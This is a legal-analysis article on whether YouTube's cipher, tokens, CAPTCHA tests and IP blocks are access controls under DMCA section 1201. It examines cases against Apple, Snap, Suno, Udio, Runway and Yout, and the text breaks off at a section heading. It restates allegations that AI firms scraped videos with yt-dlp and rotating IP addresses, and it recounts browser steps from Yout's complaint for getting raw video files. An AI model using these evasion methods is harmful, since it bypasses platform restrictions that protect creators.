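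The right comparison depends on what the scrambled part of the address does. If it only conceals the video's location, it is like an unlisted street address, and anyone who learns the address can walk in. If the server checks it before sending the video, it is more like a ticket. The amended complaint supports the ticket comparison, because the creators allege that no video file is ever "available at a static, unsigned, publicly accessible location" and that every request must carry valid, unexpired and cryptographically signed information. A judge has to accept those allegations as true on a motion to dismiss, so Apple's map comparison would need evidence to succeed.

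Apple's position is weaker than VidAngel's in one respect, because VidAngel had lawfully bought the discs it decrypted, while a YouTube viewer owns no copy of the video. But makers of DVD players needed a license to decrypt discs lawfully, while YouTube sends the software that solves its cipher to any browser that opens a public video. That makes the cipher look much less like an access control. The creators can reply that YouTube supplies the software for use in its own player, and that under *MDY* a weak access control is still an access control.

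Encryption also makes less difference to the viewer than Apple's metaphor suggests. Someone who puts a disc in a licensed player sees the film without handling a key, just as someone who opens a YouTube page sees the video. Without an authorized player, the disc is unreadable and, if the creators are right, YouTube's server does not send the file. This similarity matters most for the reasoning in *VidAngel*, which depended on the difference between permitted and unpermitted ways of accessing a film.

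Even with the DVD comparison, the creators have a harder task than the studios had. The statutory definition of circumvention expressly includes decrypting an encrypted work, which VidAngel did. The creators do not allege that Apple decrypted the video files themselves, so they probably have to rely on the definition's broader verbs, "avoid" and "bypass." A New York judge heard arguments over the same comparison in record companies' case against the music generator Udio and left the question to be decided on the factual record, according to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026).

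### Cordova v. Huneault

In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTubers, the court applied section 1201(a) to YouTube's measures. According to TechSpot, Christopher Cordova runs the channel Denver Metro Audits and Jonathan Huneault runs Frauditor Troll. Cordova alleged that Huneault had copied his publicly viewable videos and reused the footage without permission. According to his complaint, ripping tools and browser extensions can "retrieve and decrypt the obfuscated streaming URLs" and save a local copy.

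On 23 January 2026, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, who sits in Seeborg's district, refused to dismiss the circumvention claim. She held that Cordova had adequately alleged that YouTube's measures, including the rolling cipher, "effectively control access to his videos" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion to Dismiss*). She wrote that whether the public could view the videos was "immaterial" because the complaint described measures "intended to prevent unauthorized downloading."

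That last phrase is awkward for the creators because a measure intended to prevent downloading sounds like a copy control. Apple argues that DeMarchi's description places YouTube's measures under section 1201(b). The creators quote another part of her order, where she said that "measures that restrict access to downloadable files" are sufficient. On that wording, the work is behind an access control because the file is, even if the public can watch the stream. But DeMarchi doesn't fully explain why access to the file should matter when viewers already have access to its contents.

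In *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, a guest post on Goldman's blog, McCarthy (2026) criticized the decision and summarized its logic as "Viewing is public. Downloading is gated. Therefore, access is controlled." He argued that almost everything on the modern web reaches users through some combination of signed addresses, changing tokens, encryption and limits on automated traffic. If all of that counts as access control, much ordinary data collection could become circumvention, and websites could use federal law to enforce their preferences about how people use public pages.

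McCarthy wanted DeMarchi to consider a limit like the ones in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* and *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware*, in which another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, worried that section 1201 would create property rights that copyright law does not grant. As a trial judge in California, DeMarchi had less room to do this than McCarthy's criticism might suggest, because the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY* was binding. It held that a section 1201(a) claim needs no connection to infringement. McCarthy acknowledges that the appeals courts disagree, but says that judges on either side should still look for some limiting principle.

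His concern about ordinary websites would be strongest if any technical step in delivering a page counted as an access control, but the statutory definition covers only steps that are required for access. A token that helps balance traffic between servers may not qualify if the server would send the page without it. Many sites also use signed addresses that the server always checks, and these are harder to distinguish from YouTube's measures. DeMarchi did not have to settle the issue at this stage. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* groups her order with rulings that found the allegations sufficient but left the final answer for later.

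### Ted Entertainment v. Snap

On 19 August 2026, Judge Birotte of the Central District of California issued the ruling closest to the Apple case. In their complaint (Ted Entertainment, 2026), the same three plaintiffs accused Snap of circumventing the same five YouTube measures to scrape millions of videos. Snap argued that the videos were "freely accessible" on YouTube and that the measures only restricted downloads. The creators responded in June that watching a controlled stream does not mean a person already has "access" under section 1201, according to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026).

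Birotte agreed that the creators had stated a claim. In the passages that Ted Entertainment quotes, he wrote that YouTube's system "performs background authentication and authorization processes before granting access" and then imposes further technical restrictions on continued access. He concluded that these measures controlled access "by ensuring access only through the permitted channel," which was YouTube's streaming system.

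Birotte then applied *VidAngel*, under which a work does not lose its protection merely because consumers have an authorized way to reach it. The public's ability to stream the videos therefore did not defeat the claim. It was also "irrelevant" that the rolling cipher might restrict downloading, because one measure can restrict both access and downloading. He concluded that the creators had sufficiently alleged that each of the five measures was an access control. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported that Snap must face the claim.

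This answers Apple's argument better than *Cordova* did. DeMarchi focused on measures meant to prevent downloading, which left her order open to the objection that she had described a copy control. Birotte started with the checks that run before a video plays. If YouTube's servers refuse to stream to software that fails those checks, the measures restrict viewing too, and it matters less whether a judge calls the saved file a separate object of access.

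Birotte's idea of a "permitted channel" is broad, however. Many companies want people to use the company's own app or website, and a measure that enforces this preference could fit his description even when the content is free. As the creators quote him, he also found that the measures serve as "access controls, not copy controls," although he had just accepted that a measure can be both. He may have meant only that they were not *merely* copy controls.

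His decision also depends on facts that Snap can still contest. If YouTube's servers send videos to players that skip the checks, the measures do not ensure that people use the permitted channel. Snap could then argue again that the measures only discourage downloading. The creators would need evidence from YouTube's engineers, or from tests of the servers, that a request without the right credentials gets no video.

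## Rulings on YouTube's measures in New York and New England

Birotte had to follow *VidAngel* because Ninth Circuit decisions bind trial judges in California. Trial judges in New York and Connecticut are bound by the Second Circuit instead, and those in Massachusetts by the First. Since 2022, judges in those three states have issued at least six rulings on claims about YouTube's measures. All six went against the company that copied from YouTube or helped others do so, but some resolved far more legal questions than others.

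Both sides can cite the Second Circuit's DVD precedent, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal from *Reimerdes*. The court held that permission to view a DVD is not permission to decrypt it, as in the later *VidAngel* decision. But it also described section 1201(b) as covering technologies "designed to permit access to a work but prevent copying of the work," which is close to how Apple describes YouTube.

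### Yout v. RIAA

Yout runs a website where a user can paste the address of a YouTube video and get an audio or video file. In October 2019, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), a trade group for record companies, notified Google that Yout's service circumvented the rolling cipher. Google removed Yout from its search results, and PayPal later closed Yout's account. Yout sued the RIAA a year after the first notice, asking the court to declare its service lawful under section 1201. Judge Stefan Underhill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the suit on 30 September 2022 (*Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022).

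Because Yout was the plaintiff, it had to allege facts suggesting that it did not violate the statute, and Underhill had to accept those facts. He still concluded that Yout's own account showed an access control and a service that circumvented it. That ruling carries more weight than one denying a defendant's motion to dismiss.

Underhill began interpreting the statute by consulting Merriam-Webster, which defines "control" as to restrain or direct. For "access," he used the definition that Ted Entertainment later cited against Apple, which covers being able to obtain a thing as well as to use it. He reasoned that a measure can control access without preventing it, so the phrase could cover technology that restrains users from reaching the place where YouTube keeps downloadable files and downloading them. In his view, YouTube's page directs people to stream because it has a play button but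 no download button.

This nearly equates "access" with downloading. A missing button is also weak evidence of an access control, since the statute defines such a control by the information or process a person must apply to reach the work. Underhill had better evidence in Yout's description of playback. Yout alleged that a browser runs a program sent by YouTube, calculates a "signature value" and returns it to start the stream. That is a process, and it applies to watching as well as downloading.

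Yout tried to show that anyone could get the files without its help. Its complaint explained how to open the developer tools in the Chrome browser, copy a "Request URL," change the number after "range=" to zero and load the result in a new tab. A silent copy of the video then appears with a download option, and the user can get the sound separately in the same way. Underhill took these instructions as evidence against Yout. He wrote that ordinary viewers do not do this and that the steps reach the files through "a side door."

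He also inferred that the numbers after "range=" were the signature value, so that changing them bypassed YouTube's measure. This looks like a technical mistake. The numbers in Yout's example, 6713723 to 8113387, look like a range of bytes, which tells the server which part of a file to send. Starting the range at zero would just request the file from its beginning. Underhill had seen the risk of deciding without evidence. In 2021 he told the parties that their arguments had gone well beyond the complaint, and suggested that they agree on the facts or hold limited discovery. Yout filed a more detailed complaint, which he still found vague.

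Two other parts of the ruling could help YouTube creators. Yout argued that only a copyright owner can install an access control, which would exclude YouTube's measures. Underhill answered that the statute does not specify who must install the measure. Yout also claimed that everyone already had authority to download the videos. Underhill relied on *Corley* to hold that a downloader needs authority to get around the measure, and that permission to watch is not enough.

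### The appeal

Yout appealed, and more than four years after Underhill's ruling, the Second Circuit does not appear to have decided the case. Courthouse News reported that Judge Sullivan suggested at oral argument that he could use Yout to copy a video on his laptop in the courtroom. The software platform GitHub and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed briefs supporting Yout. GitHub argued that Underhill had confused controls on access with controls on the use of "a work that is already publicly accessible," and that his reading threatened developers of legitimate software. The RIAA (2024) replied that the access provisions apply to technology that restrains a user's ability to reach a work, and that Yout's allegations described such technology.

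The AI music companies Suno and Uncharted Labs then filed an amicus brief, which the RIAA answered on 10 November 2025 in its *Appellee's Response to Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The two companies may gain more from Yout's argument than Yout does. If the rolling cipher is only a copy control, Yout could still be liable under section 1201(b) for offering the public a tool to defeat it. Underhill did not decide that question because Yout had not raised it. An AI company that only used such a tool would not be liable under that section.

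In its own brief that month, Yout (2025) argued that Underhill had erased the line between access and copy controls and had created facts. The appeals court could reverse him on the second complaint without interpreting "access", by holding that he should not have guessed how the signature works and sending the case back for evidence.

Yout and the RIAA exchanged letters in spring 2026 after the Supreme Court overturned a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox Communications, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. Yout pointed to the Court's discussion of services that have lawful uses. The RIAA answered that *Cox* concerned liability for other people's infringement, while section 1201 sets its own tests for circumvention tools. That answer seems right, since a tool designed primarily for circumvention can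 violate the trafficking ban even if some customers use it lawfully. *Cox* also does not help decide whether YouTube's cipher controls access.

### The Udio rulings

Uncharted Labs makes Udio, which generates songs from text prompts. Record companies accuse the company of using yt-dlp to copy recordings from YouTube for training. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in late 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, but Sony Music continued its lawsuit.

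*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026), issued on 15 April 2026, let Sony's circumvention claim proceed. Uncharted argued that the rolling cipher is a copy control and works differently from DVD encryption. Sony argued that the cipher can be both an access control and a copy control. Hellerstein found that the complaint did not explain the measures well enough for him to classify them or to tell whether the difference from DVDs mattered. He still held that Sony had plausibly alleged both "technological measures that regulate access to its content" and Uncharted's circumvention of them.

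It is a little odd that Sony's thin description helped Sony, since a plaintiff normally has to allege enough facts to show that its claim fits the statute. Hellerstein may have thought that Sony could not reasonably be expected to know how YouTube's servers work before discovery. He did not adopt Sony's reading of "access," and he told Uncharted that it could repeat its arguments once there was a factual record. He declined to predict the outcome of the Yout appeal but said the parties could raise any decision later.

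The same judge ruled for independent musicians in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* in May 2026. "I see no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony," he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) describes the ruling as finding that the musicians had plausibly alleged circumvention of access controls. Like the Sony order, the ruling left the legal classification for later. The musicians' claim covers Spotify as well as YouTube. The two services may protect their files differently, so evidence that YouTube's cipher is an access control would not settle whether Spotify's measures are too.

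### The Suno rulings

The record companies first sued Suno, another song generator, only for infringement. During discovery they asked Suno where it got its training data, and in May 2025 it answered that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube using open-source tools such as yt-dlp and the older youtube-dl. The companies then asked to add a circumvention claim under section 1201(a). Suno had disclosed both the downloading and the tools, whereas the creators suing Apple have to infer them.

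Suno argued that adding the claim would be futile, so the judge had to apply the same test as on a motion to dismiss. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) allowed the claim on 18 August 2026. Neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit had interpreted the provision, so Saylor drew principles from other courts' decisions.

He began with the DVD cases. He reasoned that a measure need not stop everyone from reaching a work, because the statutory definition assumes that some people will reach it by the authorized process. YouTube could therefore have an access control even though its videos stream for free. "What matters is the process used to stream the videos," he wrote. The complaint did not explain that process, but he thought it reasonable to infer that YouTube's player must unscramble the file address before playing a video.

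Suno said that DVD encryption was different because it actually prohibited access. Saylor replied that, by this logic, the encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. This is a good answer to the point that YouTube sends its player software to any browser, because giving everyone the authorized means of access does not remove the requirement to use it.

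He also accepted a limit from *Lexmark*, the printer case that Apple cites for its example about streaming. A lock on the back door does not control access to a house if the front door has no lock. The Fifth Circuit applied this idea in *Digital Data Systems v. Petrolink* (2020), where a software company's interface worked only with a USB device plugged into the laptop. Users could open the database through another program without the device, so the device did not control access to it.

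Saylor found no suggestion of a similar open route to the recordings. He must have meant the copies on YouTube, since people can hear major-label songs on many other services. His reasoning therefore seems to treat access to a particular copy of a work as protected. Ted Entertainment's case depends on that idea, which Apple rejects. The creators have an easier case on this point because they say they uploaded their videos only to YouTube.

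Saylor left two factual questions open. One is whether YouTube's player must go through the cipher to reach the audio. If not, the *Lexmark* argument could return. The other is how yt-dlp and youtube-dl work. They might use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether or do something in between. Saylor said that using an authorized process, even without permission, is not circumvention. The record companies filed their amended complaint on 25 August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

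Two days after his first order, Saylor refused to dismiss the same claim in *Justice v. Suno*, whose lead plaintiff is the country musician Tony Justice. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) reports that Saylor adopted his earlier reasoning. He again declined to decide how the cipher and the tools work without a factual record, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. The second order extends the claim to independent artists but adds little to the law.

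### The Runway ruling

Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported on 3 November 2026 that a New York federal judge had also refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, which makes video generators. The ruling appears to be the first in New York on a claim of this kind against a video generator company.

AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc* traces the New York litigation to a suit filed on 18 February 2026 by Ace Cam, the company behind the YouTube channel Random Golf Club. Businessing, YouTube creator Ali Spagnola's company, sued in California nine days later, and the wiki lists the two actions as consolidated. Spagnola alleges that Runway downloaded over 1,200 of her videos, using virtual machines and changing IP addresses to avoid YouTube's limits, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ali Spagnola v Runway AI YouTube Scraping 2026*. Ted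 Entertainment accuses Apple of using much the same method.

Spagnola's complaint refers to measures that control both access to videos and copying of them, as Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) noted. Only the access control function can support a claim against Runway, unless Runway also trafficked in circumvention tools.

The outcome matches those in California, where Birotte applied *VidAngel* to Snap and the judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360. *VidAngel* did not bind the New York judge, who had *Corley* as precedent and Hellerstein's two orders as recent examples. As with Seeborg's ruling on Apple, the result alone does not show whether the judge accepted the creators' legal theory or was waiting for evidence.

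### How much law the judges have settled

Underhill went furthest, finding without waiting for evidence that YouTube's measures control access and that they were circumvented. Hellerstein decided the least, leaving open how the measures work and how the statute applies to them. Uncharted can therefore still argue that a freely viewable recording has no access control.

Saylor's position is closer to the creators' than his reference to a "developed factual record" suggests. He rejected the argument based on free viewing and held that a single authorized way in can be an access control. If evidence shows that every stream must pass through the cipher, Suno would have little left of its access argument in his court, and the dispute would shift to whether its tools circumvented anything.

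Underhill and Saylor also differ on whether it matters that a work can be reached another way. Underhill, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, quoted with approval a statement that alternative means of access are irrelevant, while Saylor treated an open route as a possible defense. The difference could matter if testing shows that YouTube's servers accept some requests without a solved cipher. Yout's browser instructions would probably not qualify as an open route, because the browser has already performed YouTube's process by the time the user copies the address.

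New York judges do not always postpone such disputes. In December 2025, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed parts of the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. The judge ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated programs should avoid, does not violate the circumvention ban, according to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. A program can ignore the file and still receive the page. If YouTube's servers refuse requests without a valid signature, as the creators allege, its measures restrict access in a way that robots.txt does not.

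### Why the Yout appeal could split the circuits

A broad ruling for the RIAA would bring the Second Circuit into line with *VidAngel* and bind the judges in the Udio and Runway cases. A ruling that publicly viewable videos have no access control would put the Second Circuit in conflict with *VidAngel*. Uncharted and Runway, the defendants in those cases, could then ask their judges to dismiss the claims, while Apple and Snap would still face them in California. The same download could violate section 1201 under the law in Los Angeles but not in New York.

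Creators would have a reason to sue on the West Coast when possible, and companies would have a reason to ask to transfer cases to courts in the East. The Supreme Court would also be more likely to take up the issue, because it often hears cases to resolve disagreements between appeals courts.

Even a clear win for Yout might not immediately create a direct conflict with the Ninth Circuit, which ruled on encrypted discs in *VidAngel* but has not decided whether YouTube's measures are access controls. The Second Circuit could distinguish DVDs because YouTube scrambles an address rather than the video file. It would probably have to draw some such distinction anyway, since its panels normally have to follow *Corley*. The two circuits would then split over YouTube only if the Ninth Circuit later approved Birotte's reasoning. If Suno's case reaches the First Circuit, that court could side with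 either one.

The Second Circuit could also disagree with the Ninth Circuit by requiring a circumvention claim to have some connection to copyright infringement. In Reddit's suit over scraped Google results, the judge left that question undecided after finding that Reddit had shown a connection, according to Loeb & Loeb. If the Second Circuit required a connection, the record companies could point to the infringement claims they have already brought. YouTube creators who sue only under section 1201 would have to show that the downloads threatened a right that copyright law protects, which could bring the dispute over AI training back into their cases.

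## Whether a check that viewers never notice controls access

Apple also argues that YouTube's measures are not access controls because viewers never have to do anything about them. This argument could defeat the creators' claim even if a free video can be behind an access control. Under the statutory definition, a measure counts only if, "in the ordinary course of its operation," it "requires" information, a process or a treatment for access.

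The word "requires" excludes measures that people can ignore and still reach the work, and "ordinary course" excludes those that keep people out only by accident or in odd circumstances. Marybeth Peters of the Copyright Office explained the latter phrase similarly in her 1997 testimony to Congress, saying it would exclude technologies with an "incidental or unintended effect of controlling access" and those that control access "only when used in an unusual way."

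Apple, which quotes her testimony, proposes a much stricter test. It says an access control must be the only gate to the work, must start closed, and must require every user to do something to get through, such as enter a password. On YouTube, a viewer opens a page and the video plays. CAPTCHA tests and IP blocks affect only traffic that looks suspicious, so Apple compares them to a transition lens that starts out clear and may stay clear forever. It also argues that YouTube keeps the video files unprotected at fixed addresses, which would leave another way to reach them whatever the player does.

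### Information that the player supplies

The statutory definition covers information, processes and treatments but doesn't specify who must apply them or whether that person must notice doing so. In response to Apple, Ted Entertainment argues that YouTube's player applies them for the viewer. The amended complaint alleges that the rolling cipher operates "for every playback of every video by every requestor," and that YouTube's servers never deliver a file without a correctly transformed signature.

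Judge Birotte accepted this reading in the Snap case. As the creators quote him, an access control need not be a "paywall, password prompt, or other measure requiring affirmative user input," and section 1201(a) does not require a user to "affirmatively interact with a visible barrier." In his view, a court should consider only whether the measure requires authorized information or an authorized process before someone can reach the work.

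The Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* supports him. Before a player could connect to World of Warcraft's servers, Blizzard's Warden software scanned the memory of the player's computer for bots and cheats. The player did not type or press anything to pass the scan, but the court still held that Warden effectively controlled access to the online game. Apple's demand for an affirmative act by the user is hard to reconcile with that decision, which Seeborg had to follow. Apple's requirement would also exclude DVD encryption, which a licensed player undoes without any help from the viewer.

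ByteDance made a better version of the argument in its own case. Its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ FAC* (2026) says, "Helping deliver a video, though, does not make a process an access control." Every website relies on background processes to send pages to a browser, and few people would call them all locks. If the cipher and tokens are just part of how YouTube moves data, the fact that playback depends on them does little to show that they control access.

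Peters's testimony suggests a way to separate the two. A step that exists to deliver data, and keeps someone out only when it malfunctions, affects access only incidentally. YouTube's cipher is harder to describe that way, because regularly changing the scrambling does not obviously help a video reach a viewer but does hinder other software. The creators will still need evidence from YouTube about what the cipher is for and what happens to requests that fail it.

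### Checks that only some visitors meet

CAPTCHA tests and IP blocks pose a harder problem for the creators because most viewers never trigger them, even in the background. Ted Entertainment compares them to a burglar alarm, which "operates in the ordinary course even when it stays silent for the homeowner."

The comparison to an alarm fits the statute's text, which refers to the ordinary course of the measure's operation, not the viewer's ordinary experience. If YouTube designed a CAPTCHA to appear when traffic looks automated, it is working normally when it appears. But an alarm responds to someone who has already got in rather than keeping them out, which is close to what Apple says about these measures.

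*MDY* helps the creators here too, because under it a measure can count as an access control even if it interrupts someone who already has access. Warden's second component ran periodically during play and removed players if it found a bot. The Ninth Circuit said that an access control can block people at the start and also "revoke access if a secondary check determines that access was unauthorized."

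Warden, however, had checked every player before letting them in, so the court did not have to decide whether the later checks would have been enough alone. This may explain why Ted Entertainment stresses that YouTube verifies the IP address on every request before serving any content. If that is accurate, YouTube has an initial check and a later one, as Blizzard did. The resemblance is weaker if YouTube lets everyone in and only counts their requests afterward.

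Apple also quotes *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, for the view that the DMCA "affords no protection to technologies designed to discriminate between categories of users." Taken literally, this would exclude passwords, which discriminate between people who have them and people who don't. Yet Apple itself gives a password as an example of an access control.

### Lexmark and the open back door

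Apple has firmer support for its claim that a measure does not control access if people can reach the work another way. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, Lexmark argued that an authentication sequence it used with its printers and toner cartridges controlled access to the Printer Engine Program, the software that ran the printer. But anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from the printer's memory without the sequence. The Sixth Circuit held that the law does not naturally cover a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open."

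The Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in *MDY*, as Chambers noted, so it binds trial judges in California. Warden did not count as an access control for the parts of World of Warcraft stored on players' own computers because players could open those parts without encountering Warden.

Apple says YouTube has the same problem because a user can go straight to a video's file address. But the creators allege that every request must carry signed information. If they are right, the comparison fails, because a printer owner in *Lexmark* needed only the printer. Someone who works out how to produce the signed information has found a way through YouTube's check, rather than a route that has no check.

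The back door argument is stronger against the CAPTCHA tests and IP blocks. A visitor who keeps traffic low can reach every public video without encountering either, so ordinary streaming could be the back door. The creators' best reply is that this back door is closed to the visitors these measures are meant to stop. A New York judge accepted a similar argument in July 2026, in a case about Google's search results.

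### Where courts have drawn the line

Judges have applied the definition to measures as weak as robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to stay away, and as strong as encryption. In Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, Judge Stein held that a robots.txt file does not effectively control access "any more than a sign requesting that visitors 'keep off the grass'" controls access to a lawn. A program can get the page without supplying any information or completing any process.

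Ziff Davis relied on *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt files as technological measures. Stein distinguished that case because the file there prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old websites. Whether a robots.txt file is a barrier or only a request can thus depend on whether software enforces it.

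Rate limits and account bans are harder to classify because a service does enforce them. In its 2024 recommendation on exemptions to section 1201, the Copyright Office concluded that measures of this kind "do not effectively control access to a work." Apple quotes the Office's reason, which was that they require users to "refrain from" certain conduct rather than to apply information or a process. The distinction is sensible because a limit on requests restricts what visitors do once they have access, and they can comply without supplying anything.

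Ted Entertainment responds that the Office had little information. In a passage about rotating IP addresses, the Office wrote that the practice "does not appear to involve the circumvention of an effective control," but said it was relying on a "thin record." The limited record gives the Office's view less weight but does not rebut its reasoning.

An Indiana court reached a similar result in *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016). CouponCabin, a coupon website, blocked traffic from internet services that its competitors were using to scrape it, and the competitors moved to servers it had not blocked. The court dismissed the section 1201(a) claim, noting that the site remained accessible to anyone whose service was not blocked.

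Ted Entertainment says the *CouponCabin* court found the measure plainly ineffective and did not rule out IP blocking in general. This distinction is risky. If CouponCabin's blocks failed because the competitors could switch servers, YouTube's could fail because Apple could allegedly switch IP addresses. The creators' stronger points are that *CouponCabin* does not bind Seeborg and that, under *MDY*, a measure need not be strong.

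Courts have been more willing to treat CAPTCHA tests as access controls. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California court held that a CAPTCHA regulates access because a user must apply information to get past it. The creators cite two later California decisions that agreed. ByteDance accepts that a CAPTCHA may qualify when all requesters must pass it to reach the work, but says YouTube's does not qualify because two automated programs could request the same video and only one might get a CAPTCHA.

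ByteDance was not entirely consistent about this, since it wrote later in the same brief that a CAPTCHA may qualify where it stands "between a requester and the work." Under that wording, YouTube's CAPTCHA could qualify for a program that had to solve it, even if not for everyone else.

### The two rulings on SearchGuard

Google's SearchGuard also treats people and programs differently. It examines each search query, and if it does not recognize the source, it sends a challenge or CAPTCHA to the browser. In December 2025, Google sued the scraping company SerpApi for circumventing SearchGuard and providing a service that does so, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*.

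Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same district as Seeborg, dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026. Section 1201(a) protects access to copyrighted works, and she wrote that where search results contain no copyrighted content, SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access," as quoted in Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*. She dismissed the part of the case about those results with prejudice, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google’s DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026), so Google cannot bring it again.

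Some results do include copyrighted material, such as licensed images in Google's Knowledge Panel information boxes. She let Google amend its complaint about these results, but it had to allege that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their works. This is because the definition that contains "ordinary course" covers only measures that require information or a process "with the authority of the copyright owner."

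Google filed a new complaint on 10 August. Shopifreaks' *SerpApi moves to dismiss Google’s amended DMCA complaint* (2026) reports that Google now cites four sources of authority, including agreements with an unnamed rights holder that date back to 2017. SerpApi (2026) moved to dismiss the new complaint two weeks later, arguing that Google still had not plausibly alleged that any owner authorized SearchGuard.

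Neither problem is as serious for the YouTube creators. They are trying to enforce YouTube's measures around copyrighted videos that they say they own, whereas Google was trying to enforce its own measure around other people's works. In the ByteDance case, the creators allege that they "delegated technical implementation of access controls to YouTube."

Eleven days after the Google ruling, Judge Engelmayer in New York let Reddit proceed with a claim over the same SearchGuard system. Reddit had sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity for scraping Reddit posts from Google's results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to material any human user could see. Engelmayer rejected this and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens the door for residents but not other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*.

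He also distinguished the Google decision. Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google, including requirements to protect against unauthorized access, while Google had alleged little more than that it had licenses. He held that an owner does not have to approve the particular measure, as long as the owner broadly authorized measures to control access. The creators' allegation that they delegated access control to YouTube would probably meet that standard.

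Engelmayer's ruling answers much of Apple's argument about categories of users. It also weakens ByteDance's objection to conditional CAPTCHA tests, since SearchGuard challenges only some visitors. But SearchGuard examines every query before Google shows any results. YouTube's CAPTCHA resembles SearchGuard more if YouTube screens every request in a similar way, and less if YouTube reacts only after a visitor has watched or downloaded many videos.

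Token checks are closer to the strong end of the range, because a server that enforces them won't send the work until it receives the right data. The main examples are the rulings on YouTube's cipher and tokens, and in most of them the courts accepted the creators' or record companies' allegations without evidence. DVD encryption, which the courts in *Corley* and *VidAngel* treated as an access control, is stronger still.

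The rulings suggest that a measure is likely to count as an access control if the server withholds the work until the visitor, or the visitor's software, supplies something, and unlikely to count if the visitor can get the work by ignoring the measure. Measures that respond to a visitor's behavior fall in between, and judges have disagreed about them.

### YouTube's five measures compared

The creators' allegations about when each measure operates, and what it demands, give the following picture:

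| Measure | When it operates | What the requester must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Every playback | A correctly transformed signature |
| Session address | Every playback | A signed address that has not expired |
| Proof-of-origin token | Every playback | A valid token from the player |
| IP blocking and rate limiting | IP check on every request; blocks after heavy traffic | An IP address that YouTube has not blocked |
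| CAPTCHA test | When traffic looks automated or suspicious | The answer to a puzzle |

The **rolling cipher** looks like the strongest candidate for an access control. It applies to everyone, it requires a process, and YouTube allegedly sends nothing without it. ByteDance objects that the complaint in its case describes the cipher as inhibiting "downloading, copying or distribution," which sounds like a copy control. The amended complaint against Apple helps the creators more because it expressly alleges that the cipher applies to every playback. Apple could still win on this measure by showing that YouTube's servers also deliver files to software that has not solved the cipher.

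Proof-of-origin tokens could be nearly as strong. Ted Entertainment told Seeborg that a user without one cannot stream a video at all. But the April complaint left open the possibility that YouTube only degrades some requests that lack a token. If so, the requester still has access to the work, and YouTube does not "require" the token for access.

The argument based on **session addresses** is a little weaker. ByteDance argues that an address expires only after YouTube has granted access, and that viewers don't notice the expiry because the player renews the address. The expiry date seems to limit reuse more than initial access. The creators have a better argument about the signature, because the server allegedly checks it before sending anything. But a judge might find that this check and the cipher are parts of a single access control, in which case the session address would add little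 to the claim.

Of the five measures, CAPTCHA tests most clearly require information, and they are the only one viewers are likely to notice. The creators can also cite several favorable decisions. But YouTube uses the tests only some of the time. Ted Entertainment alleges that large-scale scraping necessarily triggers them and that YouTube then stops streaming until someone completes the test. The creators would have a good argument about any download that YouTube interrupted this way, but a much weaker one about downloads that never prompted a test.

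**IP blocking and rate limiting** look weakest. Every request to a website carries an IP address, so a visitor supplies nothing extra. YouTube demands only that the visitor not make too many requests, the sort of rule the Copyright Office did not regard as an access control. *MDY* gives the creators a reasonable reply, especially if YouTube checks every address before it sends a video. Birotte accepted this measure and the other four at the pleading stage.

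The claim can proceed on one measure, but which measures qualify as access controls will affect what the creators have to prove later. If the rolling cipher is an access control, it protected every video that Apple allegedly downloaded from YouTube, because every request had to pass it. If only the CAPTCHA tests qualify, the creators would have to show that YouTube presented one while Apple was downloading, and which videos it was protecting at the time, but records that detailed may no longer exist.

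## What counts as circumvention and how much creators must show at the start

Even if the rolling cipher is an access control, the creators still have to show that Apple circumvented it. Apple argued to Seeborg that the creators' complaint describes no circumvention, even if every fact in it is true. He let the claim proceed, but Apple can raise the argument again once there is evidence about how it got its training videos.

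### Apple's reading of the definition

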